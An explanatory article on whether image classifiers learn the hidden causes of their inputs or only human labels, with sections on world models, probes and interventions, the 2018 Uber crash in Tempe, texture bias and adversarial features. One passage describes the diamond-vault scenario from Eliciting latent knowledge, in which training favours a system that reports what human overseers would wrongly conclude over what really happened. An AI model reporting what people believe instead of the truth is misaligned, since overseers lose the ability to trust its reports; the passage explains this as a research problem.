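# Classifiers and world models: do learned systems represent the hidden causes of their inputs, or only human labels?

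## What separates a label from the thing that caused the image

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. For images, people usually collect photographs and give each a category name, or *label*, such as "car" or "bicycle". They then adjust the millions of numbers in a neural network, a kind of mathematical function, until it gives the right label for photographs outside the collection. A model trained to predict the label of an input is a *classifier*.

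A network that labels cars well may have learned that they are solid and heavy, that they roll, and that a car which passes behind a bus comes out on the other side, or it may have learned only which arrangements of pixels people call "car". Testing it on more photographs of the same sort will not show which, because either kind of network could earn the same score. The difference starts to matter when something, such as a vehicle, acts on the label, or when the scene stops resembling the training photographs. Researchers disagree about how much networks learn beyond the labels, and some of the disagreement is about terminology.

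### From object to image to label

A labelled photograph results from a chain of causes. Light bounces off a bicycle into a camera, which records it as a grid of numbers, the pixels. Later, usually somewhere else, an annotator (a person who labels data) looks at the picture and writes "bicycle". A diagram in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on classifiers that keep working when conditions change, shows the same stages, in which variables in nature produce the pixels and human cognition turns the pixels into a label.

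The distance to the wall, the shape of the bicycle's far side and the mass that holds it in place are *hidden causes*, facts that helped produce the image but that the image does not show directly. Researchers call them latent variables. The relationship is often written x = ψ(z), where z is the hidden causes, x is the image and ψ is the whole process that turns z into x. A label that an annotator assigns by looking at x can contain no more information about z than x does, and in practice it contains only the part that the annotator noticed and had a word for.

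Some labels come from observing the object directly rather than its image. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) takes as its typical case a photographer who names the object at the scene while taking the picture, so that the object causes both the image and the label. Similarly, an X-ray may be labelled with the result of a biopsy of the same patient, which can include facts that nobody could see in the X-ray. When people gather photographs from the web and label them afterwards, a causal chain from object to pixels to label is the better description.

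ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how its labels were made. ImageNet's creators entered each category name into several search engines and used the name as the proposed label for the images returned. Annotators then saw a grid of images under one name and selected those that contained such an object. They never chose between names and did not know what the other names were.

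Tsipras and colleagues had people examine 10,000 of the pictures more closely and found that 2,156 contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of those, most people picked a different main object from the official one. A picture might be labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, even though a military uniform was more prominent. Classifiers still gave the official label far more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the objects, so they had probably learned patterns in the collection that the people did not rely on.

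A label records what an annotator believes, sometimes after a lot of prompting. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers the case where that belief is false. It describes a vault containing a diamond, and people who judge from a camera whether the diamond is still there. If a thief leaves a fake or tampers with the camera, the people answer yes. As long as the people are right, a system that reports what happened in the vault and a system that reports what a person would conclude from the video do equally well in training. When the people make a mistake, training favours the second system because its answer matches their label.

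### How much one label holds

A classifier computes p(label | image), the probability of each label given the image. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues describe a famous one in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and a variant won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The output is 1,000 probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the average log-probability of the correct label, and no other part of the objective refers to what the picture shows. The network computes layers of intermediate numbers between input and output, and two of these layers have 4,096 numbers each. A network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of internal activity it computes from that input.

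Picking one of 1,000 equally likely categories takes log₂(1000) ≈ 9.97 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a label carries at most about 10 bits. Krizhevsky and colleagues give the same figure. The picture takes up about 1.2 million bits, at 8 bits for each colour value. The labels for all 1.2 million training pictures total at most 12 million bits, and the network has 60 million adjustable numbers.

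This comparison is rough because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a photograph contains far less information than its raw size suggests. Much of that information is also detail that hardly anyone needs, such as the grain of a wall or the pattern of leaves on a tree. Still, all 10 bits of the label go to specifying the name. The label conveys an object's mass, its speed and whatever stands behind it only as far as they correlate with that name. For example, a reader can infer from "lorry" that the object is heavy, but can infer much less about mass from "bag".

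*Self-supervised learning* needs no annotator because the training task comes from the data. Engineers hide part of a picture and have the network predict it, or have the network predict the next frame of a video from earlier frames. The target is now a piece of the image, which the world produced, and it can contain thousands of numbers. *Invariant Risk Minimization* expresses the hope that some of these methods reverse nature's process, working back from the pixels to the variables behind them. They may not, since a network can also fill in a missing patch of road by continuing the texture around it.

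But labels depend on objects, and a network may be unable to tell a thousand categories apart, in any light and from any side, without recovering facts about the objects. If so, it could learn a lot about the world from a million labeled pictures, even at 10 bits per label. Researchers have proved theorems on when labels are enough.

### Predictors, representations and causal models

A *world model* is an internal model of the hidden state of an environment and of how that state changes, including in response to actions. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized the term in *World Models* (2018). They trained a large network, without labels, to compress and predict what happens in a simulated environment, then trained a small controller to use that network in choosing actions. The survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), also titled *World Models*, expresses the idea as a probability.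 Leaving out the term for rewards, it is p(s′, o′ | s, a), where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and o′ the next observation.

People use the term "world model" more loosely than that formula suggests. According to an attendee's account in *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, a panel of prominent researchers at an April 2025 workshop on world models gave substantially different definitions. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) attribute much of the confusion to the use of one name for separate things. They give the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. A *predictor* gives what the robot's camera will probably show next. A *representation of hidden state* turns the camera image into usable quantities, such as each block's position and speed and whether the blocks are touching. A *causal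 model* is used to work out what would happen if the robot pushed the red block.

Good prediction does not prove that a system represents the state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe correctly by looking up the moves so far in a table, yet few people would say that it had a model of the game. Their definition requires that a simple readout of the network's internal activity give a simplified state of the world. They leave the effects of actions for later work. Many published findings of a "world model" are findings in this weaker sense.

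Two representations can also capture the same hidden causes in different forms. One network might store the blocks' positions measured from the left edge of the table, and another from the right. *Identifiability* is a guarantee that training recovers the true hidden causes up to a stated ambiguity of this sort. In the notation above, the representation Φ satisfies Φ(x) = T(z), where T is a simple change such as a rotation or a reordering. T has to be simple because, if any change were allowed, a scrambled copy of the photograph would count as recovering the causes.

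The step to a causal model is larger, because a statistical model holds only as long as conditions stay the same, and an action changes the conditions. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses two old examples. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate.

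In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell relays a comparison by Jacob Andreas of MIT between two models of the solar system. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show the planets' relative positions next month. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

Adding actions to a predictor does not automatically close this gap. Suppose the drivers in a set of recordings brake only when somebody is in the road. A network trained on the recordings will learn that braking goes with pedestrians, and if an engineer uses it to predict what follows braking on an empty road, it may well add a pedestrian. Kori and Russo state two conditions under which a prediction from recorded actions answers the what-if question. First, each action has to occur sometimes in each kind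 of state. Second, either the actions were random, which they are far from being in ordinary driving records, or the state includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

### A bag in the road

Having only the label can cause practical problems, as in this example with invented numbers. A bag lies in the road ahead of a car driven by an *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. The system's classifier gives the label "bag" with 0.99 confidence. It would give the same label and confidence whether the bag was empty or full of cement.

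Suppose 5% of such bags hold cement. Hitting cement does 100 units of harm, hitting an empty bag does none, and braking does 1, since a needless stop on a fast road can be dangerous. Driving on then does 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of harm on average, so the car should brake. If the bag flutters in the wind, the chance of cement drops to 0.1% and the average harm of driving on drops to 0.1, so the car should keep going. The better choice changes at a 1% chance of cement, but the label stays the same.

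A better classifier would not help, because it would only raise confidence in the label, say from 0.99 to 0.999, and the label was never in doubt. The fluttering is useful evidence because wind moves a light bag more easily than a heavy one. For it to lower the chance that the bag is full from 5% to 0.1%, an empty bag has to be about 53 times as likely to flutter as a full one.

A designer could add the labels "full bag" and "empty bag". Adding labels works for properties that the designer thought of in advance and that annotators can see, but annotators often can't tell from a still photograph whether a bag is full. Another option is to drop names and record only which parts of the surrounding space are filled, a description known as *occupancy*. Occupancy is useful for things the classifier has no name for, but it doesn't help much here because a full bag and an empty one can fill the same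 space.

The system also needs memory. If the bag flutters and a parked van then hides it for a second, the system should still treat it as a light bag when it reappears. *Object permanence* means treating an object as still there, with its properties, when it is out of sight or when its label changes. Schölkopf and colleagues note that infants' understanding of physics relies on objects that they can track over time and that behave consistently. A classifier that processes each frame separately keeps no record that the bag fluttered.

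### How to test for a hidden cause

None of this establishes what happens inside the network. Two bags can get the same label but produce different internal activity, and the difference may correspond to the cement. Finding out requires experiments, which come in three kinds.

The simplest experiment is to try to read the hidden cause out of the network with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. For the bag, a researcher would show the network many videos of bags of known mass, record the activity h, and fit a formula such as mass ≈ w·h + b, where w is a list of coefficients and b is a constant. If the formula predicts mass accurately on new videos, the activity contains information about mass.

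*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several ways that probes can mislead. A powerful probe may memorise its training examples. One check is to train the same probe on random answers and subtract that score from the real one. Li and colleagues also fit an equally simple probe directly to the input. If it does just as well, the result can't be credited to the network. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

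A deeper problem is that the network may never use what the probe finds. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), distinguishes information, which is activity that correlates with the state of the world, from use, which is activity that affects what the system does next. A system can carry information that it doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment on language models in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activity.

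To test for use, researchers make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a network's internal activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, covers two common ways of doing it. One is to erase the information, by subtracting from h the part that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

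The other method is to transplant the information. A researcher takes the part of the activity that encodes mass from a video of a cement bag, substitutes it for the same part during a video of an empty bag, and checks whether the car now brakes. Li and colleagues describe an early success from 2017, in which a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A negative result is harder to interpret here too. Barez and colleagues warn that if erasing the information changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

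The remaining test is whether the representation still works after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Such a shift often exposes a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Mitchell describes a network for judging photographs of skin lesions that was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph included a ruler, because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions.

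*Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a cleaner case. The task was to sort handwritten digits into two groups, and the researchers coloured the digits so that colour predicted the correct group in training and the wrong one in the test. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, where guessing would score 50%. The same kind of network, given the digits in grey, scored about 73% both times, close to the 75% maximum possible from shape alone. The first network represented colour and used it, so colour would very likely have passed the other two tests, and only the change of conditions showed that it was the wrong thing to learn.

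## The Tempe crash of 2018, where each new label erased the object's past

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo sport utility vehicle, with an automated driving system that was still in development, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, this was the first pedestrian death involving an automated vehicle.

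The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her position until the car hit her, but it failed to predict where she would go. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber and worked out what the software had done at each moment.

### How a label became a predicted path

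Twelve days before the crash, an Uber engineer gave a talk, *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* (Ranney, 2018), that presented the software as a chain from the sensors through perception, prediction and planning to the car's controls. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the perception system combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. When the system detected an object, it began tracking the object, calculated its heading and speed, and gave it one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

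The system then used the label to assign the object a *goal*, an assumption about where such an object was trying to go. For an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software generated several possible paths from the goal and the object's *tracking history*, the places where the system had already detected it. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner adjusted the car's speed or steering.

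Three rules in this design mattered in Tempe:

- When an object's label changed, the software no longer used its tracking history to predict its path.
- An object with the label "other" had no goal. The system predicted that it would stay where it was, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could still predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

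Assigning goals by class is usually reasonable, since most vehicles follow their lanes. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for dropping the history. One possible reason is that a changed label can mean the tracker has confused two objects, so the old positions may belong to something else.

But labels also change when the tracking is working correctly. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested a roadside system that produced 48 valid tracks, each following one road user through the scene. A single test car accounted for 19 of them. The most frequent label within a track was correct for 47 of the 48 tracks, but the label could pass through several classes while the estimate of the object's size was still growing. The researchers suggest using the object's history to steady the label. Uber's system instead discarded that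 history when the label changed.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The speeds in this table come from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Tracking history used? | Predicted path |
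|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | No | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | No | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Yes | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Only while the label holds | Switches between staying still and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | No | Stays still |
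| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Yes | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | No | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | No | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The predictions that did use history were also wrong. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the object had been labelled a vehicle for only 0.3 seconds, in which a person walks about half a metre, and the system assumed that a vehicle's goal was to continue along its lane. At 2.5 seconds, the object had been labelled a bicycle for a tenth of a second. After each change of label, the system had little evidence against the goal it assumed for the new class.

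At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object on the right. That would have worked if the object had been standing still, but Herzberg was walking to the right. Within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

The prediction at 1.2 seconds was the first to put her fully in the car's way, but it was only partly right. The system had no history for the object it now labelled a bicycle, and it usually assumed that a bicycle would move along its lane with the traffic. She had by then reached the car's lane, so this assumption happened to place her in front of the car. According to the NTSB, the system never correctly predicted her path across the road.

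Her earlier positions were enough for that. At 5.6 seconds before the impact, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which begins about 6 metres from that kerb on the NTSB's road measurements. She had walked 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. The lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at the same pace she would cross it in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the impact. The car's data first place the object partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds. This estimate uses no label, but it is rough because it relies on only two positions, and live sensor data are noisier than a reconstruction.

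### How early the car had to brake

Uber limited the system's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and limited its *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. These limits determine how late a correct prediction could have come. Suppose the car is travelling at a steady 44 mph, or 19.67 m/s, on a level road, and the brakes respond at once.

Deceleration takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. In that time the car travels

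19.67 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.3 m

and loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s, which leaves 14.77 m/s. Stopping from there at the full 7 m/s² takes another

14.77² / (2 × 7) ≈ 15.6 m.

The total is about 41 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. To stop short of Herzberg, it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the moment of impact. (The NTSB's final report also contains a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is how long a much harder stop would last.)

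The car was already slowing a little for a planned right turn, and using its recorded speeds moves the deadline about a tenth of a second earlier. But the car did not need to stop fully, because slowing enough would have given her time to walk clear.

When the deadline passed, the system labeled her a "bicycle" and predicted that she would continue along the next lane, out of the car's way. The straight-line estimate from her position at 3.9 seconds would have been available about 1.8 seconds before the deadline.

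Missing the deadline also triggered Uber's emergency rules, which delayed the braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding these same limits on deceleration and jerk. Until about 2.1 seconds before impact, the system could have stopped the car with ordinary braking.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then the software used all of an object's previous locations to predict its path, even when its label changed. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

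Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash and told the NTSB that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. Uber said the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

The simulation does not test whether retaining the object's history made the difference, because the new software also gave the right label early. If that label held, there was no later label change that would have erased the history under the old rule. The new crossing goal was also available. A more informative test would feed the original sequence of labels to the old software and change only the rule about history. The NTSB describes only the combined simulation, which came from Uber.

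The company also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the method above, that shortens the stopping distance at 44 mph to about 31 metres and moves the deadline for braking to about 1.6 seconds before impact. With the old predictions, the car would still have braked too late to stop fully, because at 1.6 seconds the system was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

### The operator, the brakes and the company

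The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, not the prediction software. She was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

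Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as The Independent reported. In *What's my role?*, a study of responsibility for AI systems, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use the crash as a worked example. They warn that a human operator can become a "liability sink" who absorbs the blame for outputs caused by other people's decisions.

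The NTSB's findings partly support that concern. People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. None of this excuses Vasquez for watching television at 44 mph, but Uber relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency, so it had reason to check that she was watching the road.

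When the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. With the original limits on deceleration and jerk, braking from 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 34, because the deceleration would still have been building up when the car reached the pedestrian. Uber had also designed the system not to apply maximum braking when this could only reduce the severity of a collision, not prevent it.

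The car itself could do much better. Police tests found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Braking at that rate from 43 mph takes about 21 metres, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. With ideal brakes, the car would have stopped just before reaching her. With a 0.3-second delay, it would have hit her at around 20 mph. So even after a very late prediction, braking could have made the crash much less severe.

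Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system disabled this feature while driving the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

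Volvo's system also classified pedestrians, so using labels does not by itself cause this kind of failure. Whether a system fails this way also depends on what the label controls and what else can trigger the brakes.

Uber had ample evidence that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Yet the software that predicted pedestrians' paths did not assign a goal to people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving division had a technical safety team, but no formal safety plan and no manager for operational safety. The NTSB attributed several contributing factors to the division's poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing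 factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber's prediction rules explain why the automated system did not brake in time, but the crash had other causes too. Even with those rules unchanged, an attentive operator or a working Volvo system would probably have prevented the death or made the impact much slower.

### The networks behind the labels

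When a predicted path depends on an object's label, a small change in the classifier's probabilities can cause a large change in the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.51 and "other" 0.49, and that one new lidar scan reverses them. The evidence and the situation on the road have barely changed, but Uber's system could switch from predicting that the object would travel along a lane to predicting that it would stay still. When the label changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier motion to predict its path.

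A woman pushing a bicycle is also hard to classify for a system that must choose one label, because she fits more than one, as did the ImageNet photographs that contained objects from several categories. "Bicycle" was a fair description of part of what the lidar detected. The harm came from the rule that a bicycle in a lane will travel along it.

Uber's system detected Herzberg for more than five seconds, but according to the NTSB it treated her as a new object each time her label changed. A more accurate classifier would reduce the number of label changes. Each change does less harm if the predictor keeps the object's history. A car can also react to any occupied space, however the object in it is labeled, as Cruise's robotaxis did according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

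The crash record does not show whether neural networks learn only superficial patterns, though the crash is sometimes taken as evidence that they do. The record contains labels, predicted paths and vehicle movements, but nothing about the internal activity of any network. Ranney's slides mention both writing software and updating machine-learning models, but the NTSB does not specify which parts of the system were learned. A classifier that had learned only typical lidar shapes could have produced the same sequence of labels as one with a detailed representation of a person walking beside a bicycle, since even the latter would have had to output one of four names.

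It is unclear why the system never labelled the victim a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Some NTSB passages can be read the same way, since they attribute the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk. But the analysis in the NTSB's final report states that the system could identify pedestrians and lacked only jaywalking as a possible goal for them. If a rule about crosswalks blocked the label, its absence is not evidence about what the classifier had learned. If the classifier could have output "pedestrian" and never did, it had trouble recognising her, though the reason remains unknown.

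The system explicitly represented one hidden cause, the pedestrian's motion. Its tracker calculated objects' headings and speeds, so once it had a few of her positions, nobody would need a probe to find that motion. In Chalmers's terms, the system collected information that it then did not use, because a rule discarded an object's past whenever its label changed. To find out what the classifier itself represented, researchers would have to run it on the recorded scans and use both a probe and an intervention.

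## Image classifiers and what they use to name an object

Anyone can download a trained ImageNet classifier, so researchers can feed it chosen pictures and look at its internal activity, which nobody outside Uber could do with Uber's software. Some of the experiments show what the final label depends on, and others show what information the hidden layers contain, which can include much that never affects the label.

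Most of the early work used *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers used to think that a classifier combines edges into parts, such as wheels and car windows, and then those parts into the shape of a whole object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea against the alternative that networks mainly recognise *texture*, the repeating surface pattern of, for example, fur, skin or brick.

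Researchers had some reason to suspect that image classifiers rely on texture. BagNets are networks that use only small patches of a picture and ignore how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of pictures. The figure for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that can use the whole picture, was 92.9%.

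Ordinary photographs can't show whether a classifier relies on shape or texture, because a cat's outline and its fur appear together under the same label. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures that pair the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only pictures that four ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They then used *style transfer*, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to combine the photographs and textures into 1,280 hybrids, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each hybrid for 0.3 seconds, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

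The researchers ignored answers that matched neither half of the hybrid and calculated

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For the cat with the elephant's skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

The same design of network could also learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of images when trained and tested on the original photographs, but for 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted ones, which confirms that the repainting had removed most of the local clues. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape preference of 81%.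 By the same five-guess measure, it scored 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, though it had never trained on one, while a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the repainted ones.

The texture preference therefore came largely from the training pictures. Small patches predict ImageNet labels very well, and training strengthens whatever predicts the label.

### Cows on beaches

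A label can also depend on parts of the image outside the object. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels a commercial service returned for three photographs of cows. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. For another seaside photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

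Beery and colleagues used the three photographs as an illustration, but their main experiment used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine sites not used in training.

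A fixed camera records the same rocks and bushes in every picture, and each site has its own mix of species. A network can therefore learn to associate certain rocks with bobcats, which helps it name animals only at that site. Testing it at a new site, where the same species appear against different rocks, shows whether it recognizes the animals or relies on their surroundings.

| Input to the classifier | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
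|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away most of the background halved the error at new sites, but the network still made more than twice as many mistakes there as at known sites. So the background can't be the only problem. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also vary between sites. The mix of animals probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because it was similar overall at the known and new sites.

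When the biologists who labelled the pictures could not identify an animal in one frame, they flipped through the frames before and after it and followed the movement. The classifier had only the single frame. When Beery and colleagues used its most confident answer from each sequence, its error on whole pictures from new sites fell to 34.5%.

Researchers still use these pictures to test methods for coping with a change of place, as *WildIng* (2026) does.

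### Patterns that people cannot see

Besides visible cues such as a beach or an elephant's skin, classifiers use patterns that people can't see. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alterations exploit real regularities in photographs, which help to predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Researchers had often treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

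To test this, they built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. Take a photograph x of a dog and choose a target label t, such as "cat". Then search among all the pictures within a small distance ε of x for the one that a trained classifier C most readily calls a cat:

x_adv = argmin L_C(x′, t), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a training set to bring a classifier closer to answering with a chosen label. A photograph of a dog altered toward "cat" still looks like the same dog, but it goes into the new training set with the label "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with their real labels.

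If the alterations had only exploited flaws in C, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats. This is how often it gave the right label, on a set of small pictures in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and on a cut-down version of ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
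| Altered pictures, target labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the best evidence. With random targets, an alteration may make a picture look very slightly more like its target, and another researcher found that this resemblance could produce a small part of the accuracy. In the last row, a fixed rule sets the targets, so every dog is altered toward "cat" and labeled "cat". A network could predict these labels perfectly in training from the dogs' visible features, but it would then call real dogs cats. To label real cats correctly, it had to learn the invisible pattern, even though the visible features were paired with the wrong label.

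Ilyas and colleagues define a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, or E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is *robust* if it stays useful after the worst permitted alteration δ, or E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness, so it does not favor a tail over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

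Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are outside label training. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and the paper concludes that it can't.

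It also isn't clear whether the patterns come from the animals, the cameras or the way people collected the pictures. The experiment shows that the patterns predict labels on new photographs from the same collection, but it doesn't show whether they would do so on photographs from other collections.

### Position, size and pose in the hidden layers

These experiments all measure only the label, but in 2016 neuroscientists studied the layers that produce it. They used computer graphics to draw 64 objects in eight categories, such as cars, chairs and fruits, with random positions, sizes and poses, and pasted them onto randomly chosen photographs. Because the backgrounds were random, a probe could not work out anything about the object from them.

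The network was trained only to name objects, with no labels for where an object was, how large it looked or which way it faced. Simple probes could still estimate all of these properties from its hidden layers, and the best estimates for each came from the top hidden layer, the last one before the label. Similarly, in the monkey brain, a high-level visual area that supports object recognition carries this information in a more accessible form than the areas that feed it.

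Training a classifier on categories doesn't require it to discard an object's position, even though a dog is a dog wherever it stands. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, point out that a network may discard such information or keep it in a part of its activity that doesn't interfere with the category.

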